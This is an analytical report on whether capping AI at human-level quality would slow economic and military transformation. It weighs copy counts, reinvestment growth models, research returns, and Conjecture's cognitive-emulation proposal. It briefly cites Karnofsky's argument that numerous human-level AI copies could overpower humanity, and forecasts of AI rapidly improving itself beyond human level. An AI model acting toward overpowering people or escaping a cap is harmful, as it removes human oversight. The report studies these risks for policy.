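# Whether capping AI at human quality would slow economic and military transformation

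## What a cap at human quality limits and what it leaves free

A quality cap would keep every artificial intelligence (AI) system at or below human ability without limiting how many systems run. Researchers propose such designs mainly for safety. People know roughly what other people can do, and laws, workplaces and armies developed around human ability. Nobody has comparable experience with a machine much cleverer than its supervisors. Whether a cap would also slow the changes that AI brings to economies and armed forces is disputed.

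Suppose that no AI is ever better than a capable person at anything, including coming up with ideas. A firm could still rent an AI bookkeeper about as good as a decent human one, and an army could do the same for a logistics officer. Change might still come too fast for governments, courts and general staffs to manage, because an AI workforce can grow as fast as somebody can buy the hardware to run it on. A human workforce grows slowly, since each new member takes about twenty years to raise and train.

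### Number, speed and quality

How much work AI does depends on how many copies run at once (number), how fast each one thinks (speed) and how good its thinking is (quality). As a first approximation the three multiply:

AI labour ≈ number × speed × quality

A cap at human quality limits how well each AI copy works, but not how many hours it works, how fast it thinks or how many copies run. As an illustration, a copy that thinks at human pace and exactly as well as a competent professional could work all 168 hours of the week, while the professional works about 40. If one "AI worker" means the work of one full-time person, this copy counts as 4.2. If it thought ten times faster, it would count as 42. A hundred thousand of these faster copies would count as 4.2 million AI workers, though none would do the job better than the professional.

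Forecasts of advanced AI often combine gains in number, ability and speed. Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that automated AI research could soon produce billions of AI agents, each more able than the top human performers in nearly every field and far faster at thinking than any person. A quality cap that held would rule out the superhuman ability. It would still allow billions of agents that think far faster than people, though perhaps not as soon.

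The multiplication is crude. A thousand physicists working for one year can't always do what one physicist could do in a thousand years, because some problems have steps that must be done in order. Faster thinking helps much more with such problems than extra copies do. Speed also improves the quality of results when time is limited. A chess player with an hour for a move will usually beat the same player with a minute, so an AI that thinks sixty times faster than its opponent plays better chess under the same time limit, even if each individual thought is no better. A regulator who tested what a system could achieve in a fixed hour would therefore be limiting speed as well as quality. Testing the system and a person with the same amount of thinking would avoid this.

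The owner of a fixed amount of computing capacity (compute) can usually run fewer copies of an AI quickly or more copies slowly. Limiting the amount of compute would be a scale cap, which is a different policy from a cap on quality.

### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

The main proposal for capping quality by design is *Cognitive Emulation*, which Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, published in February 2023. The company withheld most of the technical detail, saying that other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could.

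Conjecture objected to developers gaining new AI abilities by putting more compute into training a neural network and finding out afterwards what it can do. People discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, only long after its release. Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works very well without anyone knowing why. Much of human intuition also counts as Magic. A developer who adds more Magic at every step cannot tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous.

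The alternative, in Conjecture's example, is a machine that plays chess well for the same reasons a strong human player does. To build such a cognitive emulation, engineers would reproduce the steps of human thought rather than simulate neurons. They could use neural networks, ordinary code or anything else that worked, provided that the description of those steps stayed true and nothing unexplained went on underneath. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which forbids unsafe uses of memory by default and requires programmers who want to take the risk to mark that code "unsafe". A cognitive emulation would also need some Magic, and its builders would keep track of where it was and why they had used it.

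Conjecture deliberately called such systems "boundable" rather than aligned. A strongly aligned AI would pursue humanity's interests even when unsupervised. A boundable AI need not care about those interests, but its makers understand it well enough to say in advance what it cannot do. They do not expect it to work safely without supervision. Conjecture wrote that the design would "limit" systems to the human range, then corrected this in a footnote to say that it would allow the user to limit them. This concession means that the user has to maintain the cap, and a different user might choose not to.

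Conjecture did not think people are especially trustworthy, either. It expected human thinking to go wrong under sufficiently strange conditions, such as 100,000 years of self-improvement. But it argued that humanity has long experience of the conditions in which human minds work tolerably well, and none with other kinds of mind. It had written that people know a great deal about building safe and beneficial systems at the human level. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, replied that people plainly do not, since they cannot even build a corporation whose leaders behave well.

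Under the proposal's test, any scheme that involves people should carry on much as before if cognitive emulations replace them. This is a good test of quality, but it replaces people one for one. Replacing the forty clerks in a tax office with forty emulations might change little, but no one has any experience of replacing them with forty million. Conjecture argues that ordinary law would fail for advanced AI because law tacitly relies on human limits of capability, emotion, culture and self-preservation. But law also relies on limits of number and pace. Courts, for example, expect only about as many lawsuits as people have the time and money to bring. Conjecture's list omits these limits, and nothing in the design would restore them.

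The list also contains a tension, because the company wanted systems that a user could assign almost any task, yet expected to leave out most human emotions, values and desires. A worker with no fear of prison or dismissal lacks some of the limits the law relies on.

Conjecture said bluntly that a malicious or negligent user could still wreck everything, and that it aimed only to reach a world in which "it is possible to not blow things up". Its plan set no limit on the number of copies of a system or on their speed, and if anything it needed heavy use. People would use bounded systems to "vastly" accelerate research, above all research on how to align AI far beyond the human level, and so end the most dangerous period.

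If AI systems no better than people can vastly accelerate alignment research, they might do the same for chip design, robotics or weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a quality cap keeps change slow. A defender of the plan can reply that alignment research employs few people and needs little besides thought and computers, while a chip factory needs clean rooms, rare machines and years of construction. That may well be right, but then these physical requirements hold back the chip industry, and the cap adds little.

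The programme is over or nearly over. By late 2024 the company had made cognitive emulation the last of five phases in a plan for better AI software. The first four were a hosting platform, a programming language for combining language models with ordinary code, ways of adding many small components while keeping track of them, and ways of training a model so that engineers would know what it had learned. The company reported a fair amount of work on the emulation phase but put off explaining how it would reproduce human thinking. It could not afford the training it most wanted to try, which would start from a model that had learned patterns but no facts. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, its co-founder and chief executive, announced that the company was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI.

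Competition would have been an obstacle as well as money. Conjecture conceded from the start that its route to general AI was the slower of two. It compared its own route to Deep Blue, a chess program that took a lot of bespoke human work, and the other to AlphaZero, which was far stronger and in some sense simpler. If a laboratory takes the slower route while its rivals take the faster one, it caps only its own AI. Leahy later described the choice to build AI that nobody understands as political, a matter for governance more than engineering.

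Conjecture did not claim to have invented the broader idea that AI should imitate human reasoning. It named the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, the research organisation Ought and, partly, Christiano as having similar ideas. A closely related idea is the economist Robin Hanson's "em", a simulation of a physical human brain. People who trust ems trust the process that makes them, because a faithful copy should behave as the original person would even if nobody understands its workings. Cognitive emulation was supposed to be trustworthy because people could understand the system itself. This difference matters a lot for safety but little for the pace of change, because an owner could copy either kind of system at will, and neither has to think at the speed of a biological brain.

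### Three meanings of "human level"

Conjecture wrote of a "human(ish)" range of capabilities, which leaves open how high the cap is. The cap could be set in at least three places.

Under a cap at the median person, an AI could do what an ordinary adult can do after ordinary instruction. It could answer customers' questions, check invoices or, given a suitable vehicle, deliver parcels, but it could not design a drug. Copies of it might fill an enormous number of jobs, though people would still do most of the inventing.

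A higher cap, set at the level of the expert in each field, would allow AI to be as good as a competent professional at any job, including scientific research and AI research. Arguments that human-level AI could transform the economy generally require only this level of ability, because a system that does every job as well as the people now paid to do it can replace labour anywhere.

The highest human-quality cap would be set at the level of the best person in each field, so a system could match the strongest living mathematician or the most gifted chip designer. Such people are valuable today partly because they are rare, but a cap on quality alone would allow ten thousand copies of a system as good as the world's best chip designer.

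Under either of the two higher ceilings, a system could have broader expertise than any person without exceeding the cap in any single field. No one is an expert in tax law, virology and compiler design at once, but a system that reached the expert ceiling in every field would be. Anyone who wants AI "no better than a capable person" therefore has to decide whether breadth counts. The cap would also have to apply field by field, because today's systems surpass the best people at some tasks and trail ordinary people at others.

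### How fast is explosive growth?

"Too fast to manage" needs some measure, and the usual one is the growth of world output. Explosive growth means growth of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times recent rates. The difference is easier to feel as a doubling time. An economy that grows at a rate g each year doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. At 2% a year this gives 0.693 / 0.0198, or about 35 years. At 30% it gives 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

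Over a decade, growth of 2% a year makes an economy about 22% larger, while growth of 30% a year makes it nearly fourteen times larger. At 30%, the economy would almost triple during a government's four-year term and would be some fifty times larger by the time an air force received the aircraft from a fifteen-year fighter programme. It is hard to see how legislation, arms control or military procurement, as countries now practise them, could keep up with growth that fast.

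The 30% growth threshold is a convention, and trouble could start well below it. At 10% growth a year, output doubles in a little over seven years. China grew at roughly that rate for about three decades, but the world as a whole never has. Output is also an imprecise measure of military change, since a state could put cheap AI labour into drone production and planning staffs long before its total output doubled.

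Some growth models produce explosive growth from AI that is no better than people, and much of the dispute over quality caps is about whether to believe those models. One view is that AI workers of merely human quality could transform economies and armed forces within years by numbers alone, if their owners can copy them, run them around the clock and pay for more of them out of what they produce. A second view is that a quality cap would slow change a good deal, because the fastest routes depend on AI that is better than the best people, above all at improving AI. A third is that bottlenecks set the pace with or without a cap, because it takes time to obtain energy, materials and human consent, run experiments and build things, however clever or numerous the AI workers become.

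## The case that numbers and reinvestment are enough

Training an AI system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer with enough machines to train the first human-level system can run a great many copies as soon as training ends. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is the best-known attempt to estimate how many. It is a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, so he left superhuman ability out of the estimate.

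### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky imagined one system, finished around 2036, that could do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He took his figures from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much compute such a system would need, largely by comparison with the human brain. Training would take 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic in which people count compute), and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP every second. Dividing one by the other gives the amount of work that the training compute could pay for:

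10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky noted that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the American armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He could have given a higher figure, because 300 million copies working around the clock would count as about 1.3 billion AI workers. If the developer had finished training in three months instead of a year, the machines used for training could also run four times as many copies at once.

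Only the ratio of training compute to running compute matters here. Karnofsky set running compute at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate and training compute at ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. He noted that her central assumptions would have given an even larger ratio than these seemingly generous ones, because they imply a later system that takes much more compute to train.

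Both inputs are out of date. In 2022 a language model answered straight away, using roughly the same amount of compute for each word. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also improved answers by letting a model reason at length first, which uses more compute on every task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calculates that if a developer reaches a given level of ability by using a hundred times more compute per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would then become 3 million.

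The assumed cluster was also enormous. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the practical output of an H100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip, at 40% of about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would need about 20 million H100s running for a year. If human-level AI arrives after a training run a hundred times smaller, the starting population is also a hundred times smaller. With both corrections, the 300 million copies become 30,000, roughly the staff of one large company.

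That may be too low, since developers also own chips that they do not use for training. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI alone had the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could then do. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. A rough calculation on the blog 01.me, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), gives only 6.8 million for the whole world, but one of its methods starts from the revenue of AI companies, so it measures what customers buy more than what the chips could do. Since this estimate for the world is lower than the one for OpenAI alone, it is best not to rely on any of these figures to within a factor of ten.

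### Could an economy absorb them?

A common reply to Karnofsky is that it hardly matters how many copies a developer could run, because nobody could put them to use. If an insurer with 5,000 employees suddenly gained 100,000 competent new colleagues, somebody would have to decide what they should do, give them access to the right files, check their work and stop them from duplicating it. The insurer's customers would want no more insurance than before. A drug company could design many more medicines, but each would still need trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval.

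This argument seems right about the first months, and it is a good reason to doubt that the world would look very different within a year of the first human-level system. It is weaker over a decade, because AI workers can manage other AI workers and firms will have had years of practice with less capable systems. Research in mathematics or software also splits into many separate projects that need little coordination.

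The economy also doesn't have to invent new jobs for AI workers, since they could start with existing ones. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* considers what would happen if AI did all the work that people can do remotely. In the most conservative scenario the economy doubles, and in an optimistic one, which the author finds more likely, it grows more than tenfold. But these estimates of the economy's size don't include a timeline, and a doubling over twenty years would mean growth of only 3.5% a year.

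Demand is also a problem. When a country's population doubles, so does its number of consumers. AI workers would add output without adding consumers, so each person would have to consume far more, or the extra output would have to go into investment. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that the objection has some force, but reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest residents of their own country. Raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times over without new technology, if resources allowed it. They still expect explosive growth to be significantly harder to reach if AI cannot speed up research.

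### A workforce that pays for its own growth

A small starting population matters less if it grows quickly. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, and Epoch AI points to Nvidia and OpenAI as examples. At one doubling a year, 30,000 copies would pass 300 million in the fourteenth year.

On the numbers view, the AI workers' earnings pay for the chips. Karnofsky expected AI copies with the skills of scientists, software engineers and financial traders to earn enough to buy or rent more hardware, and so to reach a population of billions.

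The arithmetic is short. Suppose that each AI worker produces output worth v a year after its electricity and other running costs, and that building one more worker, chips and housing included, costs c. The owners spend a share s of the output on new workers, and a fraction d of the existing ones wears out each year. With N workers, total output is vN. That buys s·vN/c new workers while dN old ones drop out. Dividing by N gives

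growth rate of the workforce = s·v/c − d

If an AI worker earns back its cost in one year (v = c), owners reinvest half of what their workers produce (s = 0.5), and a fifth of the workers wear out each year (d = 0.2), then 100 workers become 130 after a year. The original 100 produce enough to pay for another 100, but owners reinvest only half of that, which adds 50, and 20 of the old workers wear out. The workforce and its output therefore grow by 30% a year, which is explosive growth, even though the new workers are no better at the job than the original 100.

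The result depends heavily on v/c. If the workers took two years to earn back their cost, growth would fall to 5% a year, and if they took more than two and a half years, the workforce would shrink. Forethought says the first human-level systems might cost more to run than people earn, because they have to reason for so long. They would then make no profit to reinvest, at least until running costs fell. But the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to measurements summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

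Quality enters this formula through v. An AI worker half as productive as another, for the same price, takes twice as long to pay for itself. Quality therefore matters even on the numbers view, but human quality may be enough, and a cap at that level would remove only the further gains from going beyond it. Even under the cap, the owner of an AI system has advantages over an employer of people. Companies that hire people get a wide spread of ability and diligence, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the owner can pick the best version of the system and copy only that one. The owner can also spread the cost of training over every copy.

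Erdil and Besiroglu based their estimate of c on one by Joe Carlsmith, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the chip prices of the time, they put c at about $15,000 per worker. They don't say clearly whether this is the price of the hardware or the cost of running it for a year, but on their own figures the necessary share of an H100 would cost about $19,000 to buy, so the hardware reading is reasonable. For v, an average American worker produces well over $100,000 a year. With these numbers, the simple formula implies that the workforce grows severalfold every year, which is hard to believe.

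The fault lies in treating v as fixed. A million extra workers with no additional machines, vehicles or buildings would soon get in each other's way. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore use a model in which investors build up AI workers and ordinary capital together. Labour gets a weight of 0.7 in production and capital 0.3, doubling both doubles output, and technology never improves. In that model growth exceeds 30% a year if

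c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

If c is $15,000, the economy has to save and invest about 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. If chips and machines wore out at around 30% a year, the necessary share would rise to about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. A delay of a few years between paying for AI workers and getting them would lower the growth rate only slightly.

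The weak point is the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's higher figure is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would raise c to $150,000. The economy would then have to invest everything it produced, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would look unlikely at those prices. They also leave out the cost of robots and the chance that surging demand would raise the price of chips. They describe the calculation as evidence that explosive growth is "not unlikely", and say they do not strongly endorse the result.

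### Adding research

Reinvestment by itself gives fast growth at a steady rate. For growth to keep accelerating, output per worker has to rise, and if the workers get no better, their tools and methods have to. Economists often describe how research does this with an idea-production equation:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as much if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, and negative if new ones are harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

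The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 how much harder ideas were becoming to find in the American economy. With λ set to 1, their figures imply that φ is about −2.1. Dividing the equation by A gives the rate at which technology improves, δ · R^λ / A^(1−φ). After technology has doubled, a country would therefore need 2^3.1, or almost nine, times as many researchers to keep it improving at the same rate.

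The same relation read the other way gives the returns to research, r. Along a path of steady progress, A rises in proportion to R^r, where

r = λ / (1 − φ)

By Bloom's figures, r is 1/3.1, or about a third, so each doubling of the research workforce supports a level of technology about 26% higher.

Against this gain stands whatever investment cannot increase, for which the usual example is land. Call its share in production m. If m is 0.1, doubling all the workers and machines multiplies output by 2^0.9, or 1.87, since the land has stayed the same. Now let the AI workforce double in research as well as in production. Output rises by a factor of 2^(1−m+r), and output per worker by 2^(r−m). Growth accelerates if each doubling of the workforce raises output per worker, which requires

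r > m

With r at a third and m at 0.1, every doubling of the workforce makes each worker nearly 18% more productive, thanks to better technology. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase in the workforce would raise v by about 70% and the annual growth rate from 30% to about 66%. This estimate somewhat overstates the speed, because discoveries would lag behind a workforce whose growth was accelerating. But if r were smaller than m, each doubling would make workers less productive and growth would fade.

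The condition comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He uses a share of 0.1 for the fixed factor as an example, not as a measured value. That share would have to more than triple before growth stopped accelerating, which is a fairly wide margin. However, other scarce inputs could add to the share, and some may be harder to do without than land is in this kind of model.

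What would a quality cap change? Let q be the quality of each worker, with a person at 1, and replace N workers everywhere by qN. Output per worker is then proportional to

q^(1+r−m) · N^(r−m)

Worker quality, q, multiplies the whole expression but does not change the exponent on N, so it is not part of the condition for acceleration. With better workers, growth would start at a higher rate and output would reach any given level sooner. A cap at human quality holds q at 1 and does not change r or m.

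Bloom's estimate also suits the capped case fairly well, because the researchers he studied were human. Applying it to AI of human quality takes less guesswork than applying it to superintelligent AI, which would require estimating how much better such a system would be at finding ideas.

The algebra counts two half-as-good researchers as equal to one good researcher, which cannot be true of every discovery. Copies of one system may also think more alike than different people do. If they duplicated each other's work so much that λ fell from 1 to 0.3, with φ unchanged, r would drop to about 0.1 and its margin over land would disappear.

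### The evidence from history

Davidson also argued from history. On the usual estimates, world economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred years to reach 3%. One explanation is a feedback loop that ran for most of human history, in which new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when parents in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output then raised income per person instead of the population. Growth in income per person at the economic frontier, which economists usually take to be the United States, has stayed near 2% a year since about 1900. If owners can turn output into AI workers, the loop could start again.

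This history is the best evidence for the numbers view. Growth rose about a hundredfold over ten thousand years while the human brain changed little. In that sense, people have always lived under a quality cap. They did accumulate writing, schools and better institutions, but AI workers of human quality could use all of these from the start.

Davidson also cites a natural experiment from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. People in all five were hunter-gatherers at the start. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by starting population. We would expect this if more people produce more ideas, but five cases are few, and the larger regions differed from the smaller ones in many ways besides population.

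The long record of growth is also unreliable, because there are no national accounts from 5000 BCE. Growth may not have accelerated much before 1500. Many economists prefer to explain the modern rise by a single transformation around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson thinks the loop was important but does not explain everything. His colleague David Roodman fitted a model of the loop to the long record and found that growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model could easily explain.

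AI workers would also have to replace people in both parts of the loop, making goods and doing research. Davidson examines versions of the growth models in which machines can replace people in either or both. With Bloom's estimate and a fixed factor such as land, replacing people in only one does not produce lasting acceleration. AI scientists, for example, would not be enough if people still had to do most of the building.

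In some of these models, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which critics take as proof that something is wrong with the models. Davidson answers that all such models apply only within limits, and that they can describe the approach to those limits without describing what happens beyond them.

He was cautious about the forecast. He put the chance of explosive growth at more than a third if AI could replace human workers throughout the economy. His overall estimate for this century, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds such AI in time, is more than 10% in the report's conclusion and about 30% elsewhere in the report. He thought it less likely than not that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30% a year, but admitted he had spent very little time on the question.

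Economists surveyed about growth up to 2100 were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. The survey had not asked them to consider advanced AI, so their answers are poor evidence of what they would expect if somebody built it. Davidson gave more weight to William Nordhaus's seven tests of American economic data for signs of approaching explosive growth. Five showed no movement towards it, and the other two showed movement so slow that it would arrive around 2100. The data ended in 2014, well before the current spending on AI, but the results led Davidson to lower his odds of explosive growth before 2040.

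### How confident the later work is

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu are somewhat more confident, putting the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Two of the three drivers they identify are the loops described above, in which output pays for more AI workers and more AI workers find more ideas. For the research argument, they also take their estimate of r, 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues. Their agreement with Davidson is therefore not independent confirmation, because an error in that estimate would make both calculations wrong in the same way.

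Erdil and Besiroglu's other driver is a one-off jump in output from rapid automation, which would not need either loop. If AI can do nine-tenths of all tasks in practically unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the remaining tenth, each of those remaining tasks gets ten times as much human labour. They also assume that tasks can only partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a shortage in one holds back all the others. Once the automated tasks are no longer in short supply, output rises by another factor of ten, for a total gain of a hundredfold.

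That calculation is much weaker than it looks, because it needs people to change jobs on a vast scale and AI to do its share of the work almost without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could then run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, far fewer than the human labour force. A hundredfold rise would also average less than 30% a year if it took more than about eighteen years. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments and advise against relying on it if the other two fail.

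They consider nine objections and find none decisive, partly because critics seldom say how much growth an obstacle would still allow. They take scarce inputs and regulation seriously, but think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They also warn that forecasting explosive growth means using growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2020 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of economic models whose results range from a modest acceleration in growth to infinite output in finite time. Much depends on how completely machines can replace people. Davidson describes an early model by Robin Hanson in which computers automate all labour and growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. Hanson's model doesn't require AI researchers, but it assumes that computers' productivity doubles every two years.

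*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) adds a feedback loop that runs through data. As firms produce, they generate records of how people and machines did the work. They can train AI on those records, which makes machines more productive and worth using for more tasks. If the stock of machines stays fixed, automation slows down, and people keep a long tail of tasks in which they remain cheaper. If firms can invest in more machines, growth explodes in finite time, even when data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly.

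That contrast supports the emphasis on reinvestment, since the same technology produces slow or explosive change depending on whether owners can add machines. But Farboodi and colleagues also assume that data can make each machine more productive without limit. A quality cap would allow productivity gains that came from cheaper or faster work, but not those that came from doing a task better than any person could.

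## The case that a quality cap slows change

People who want to keep AI near the human level have mostly argued that this would be safer, and have written little about the pace of change. Conjecture never claimed that its systems would slow an economy down. The earlier *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) recommends restricting an AI's computing power so that it does not outdo people by several orders of magnitude at tasks such as arithmetic. A limit on operations per second would reduce an AI's speed as well as its quality, but it too was proposed for safety. This report therefore has to supply most of the argument that a cap would slow the economy.

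Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) comes closest to arguing that a quality cap would slow change. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. He wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. At present only people combine all three, and he thinks an AI with all three could replace workers one for one. He grants that AI at the human or expert level "could be manageable", even if it acted on its own, because the world already contains many very smart people and more or less manages them. But he doubts that AI would stay at that level, because he expects competition and self-improvement to carry it further.

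Aguirre accepts that his limits would delay cures for diseases, and calls this delay "a real cost". He expects AI to replace far fewer workers outright under the limits, but thinks it would probably still displace a huge number over years.

Much of that slowing would come from Aguirre's limit on autonomy. He wants to give powerful tools to existing scientists instead of building "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", so research would still depend on the number of human scientists. A quality cap alone would allow the server farm, as long as none of the million was better than the best human scientist. His expectations about jobs and cures are therefore weak evidence for what a quality cap would do.

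### Slower than what?

A cap could slow change and still leave it too fast for governments to handle. Suppose uncapped AI could make a century's worth of technological progress in one year, and capped AI would need ten. The cap would slow progress tenfold, but governments would still face a century of change in a decade.

An argument can therefore be correct about the most extreme speeds but give little reassurance about the first decade after human-level AI arrives. That decade probably matters more to legislatures and general staffs, because they would have to adapt to AI workers for the first time, with their existing laws and officers.

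### AI that designs better AI

A cap that held would prevent AI from designing successors cleverer than people, which could then design still cleverer ones. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Davidson described how fast he thought this could happen. AI would first make its developers about five times as productive. Not long afterwards, it would be able to do everything that staff at the leading laboratories do at a computer. He thought a natural and even conservative guess was that AI's capabilities would then improve a thousandfold within a year, unless developers deliberately slowed down. AI would soon far surpass the smartest people, and even very large teams of them.

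Such a loop can keep getting faster. Suppose, for example, that AI of human quality takes two years to design a system twice as good, and that each doubling of quality halves the time needed for the next. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on. A cap at human quality would prevent all of them. Without a cap, ten doublings would take just under four years and produce a system about a thousand times as good as a person, though it is unclear what that would mean.

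If the loop is this fast, a cap makes an enormous difference within the first decade. But if each doubling takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements come first, only two doublings fit into ten years. Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth, and the case for a cap is much stronger if the loop is fast.

Even in the first, the cap does not keep change at its present pace. Aguirre describes several slower feedback loops in AI development, some of which do not need AI better than people. Success attracts investment, which pays for better hardware over several years, and people develop new models every year or two with help from existing ones. A cap would stop these loops from raising quality above human level, but they could still make AI cheaper and more plentiful.

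Part of Davidson's forecast also depends on AI becoming cheaper to run. He imagines hundreds of millions of AI workers looking for improvements, each of which might make some layer of the software three times as efficient. An owner could use such a gain to run three times as many copies on the same chips, without making them cleverer. The cap does not forbid such gains, though how far they could go is a separate question.

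The loop is therefore a good reason to expect a cap to prevent the most extreme rates of change. It is a reason to expect a slower first decade only if AI would otherwise have quickly passed human level and the extra quality would have mattered outside the laboratory.

### How much extra intelligence is worth

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land. The marginal return to intelligence is how much more you get done, and how much sooner, by being a little smarter. It can be low if something else is in short supply. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots. More intelligence may add little where experiments take a fixed time, data are missing, a system is too chaotic to predict, people or laws stand in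 the way, or physics sets a limit.

Amodei's forecast is for AI well above any human-quality cap. He imagines a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the same definition for the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. Aguirre lists molecular manufacturing, uploaded minds and exotic physics among the things that people who want superintelligence hope to get from it. Nobody knows how to design any of these. A defender of the cap can fairly say that these forecasts do not apply to AI that designs no better than people do.

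However, Amodei does not expect even AI that outperforms Nobel winners to work at unlimited speed. He guesses that it could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, about ten times the normal rate. He is open to a thousand years' progress in the same period, but very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in one year. Experiments and new equipment take time, and scientists have to repeat some steps because they cannot work out every result in advance. If he is right, these delays would prevent some of the most extreme speeds in biology even without a cap.

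He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will affect the wider world less than people imagine, because other shortages will matter more. This weakens the case that a cap would slow change, since forbidding extra intelligence will not slow progress much if that intelligence would soon have stopped adding much.

Amodei thinks tenfold progress is probably close to the fastest change society can absorb without extreme turbulence. A cap would therefore have to bring the pace well below tenfold to make the first decade comfortable. Whether it would do so depends on why he expects a tenfold speed-up.

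Amodei thinks that a small number of major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Biologists make about one a year, and most of the credit goes to a tiny number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes that such discoveries could come at ten times the present rate or more with "a lot more talented, creative researchers".

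That phrase matters because it refers to more people of a kind who already exist. If the cap were set at the level of the median person, his evidence would support its defenders, since a million average people might never have seen what CRISPR was good for. But the same evidence would work against them if the cap were set at the level of the best person in each field, because people made all the discoveries on his list, and such a cap would allow thousands of AI biologists as good as the ones who made them.

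Amodei also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. He thinks scientists miss some of them because they fail to connect pieces of existing knowledge. A capped AI that was expert in every branch of biology could make more of those connections, unless the cap also restricted its breadth of expertise.

The same reasoning applies outside biology. A cap might put off molecular manufacturing indefinitely, but people can already design drones, industrial robots and chip factories. The need for superhuman design is therefore a reason to expect a cap to delay the most advanced technologies. It is a reason to expect a slower first decade only if the cap is low, or if the changes people fear in that decade depend on inventions the best human engineers couldn't make.

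### Better minds or more minds

A defender can also argue that headcount is a poor substitute for quality in research. If research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, because they duplicate one another's work, a workforce a million times larger produces only a thousand times as much. If output rises with the fourth root, that workforce produces about 32 times as much.

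Better researchers need not suffer the same loss. Two people may unknowingly try the same experiment, but one person who is twice as good does not waste half the effort repeating it. To allow for this, write research output as

output ∝ q · N^λ

where q, N and λ again stand for quality, number and the allowance for duplicated work. Unlike in the earlier growth calculation, extra quality is worth more here than extra numbers whenever λ is below 1. Matching researchers who are q times better takes q^(1/λ) times as many people.

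| Exponent λ | Output of a million times as many researchers | Headcount needed to match researchers ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 1/4 | 32 times | 10,000 times |
| 1/10 | 4 times | 10 billion times |

These differences could matter in the first decade. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and its funders want ten times the output. If the exponent is a half, they need a million researchers, which a large AI developer might be able to supply. If it is a quarter, they need a hundred million, which on Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate would use up all the world's computing hardware.

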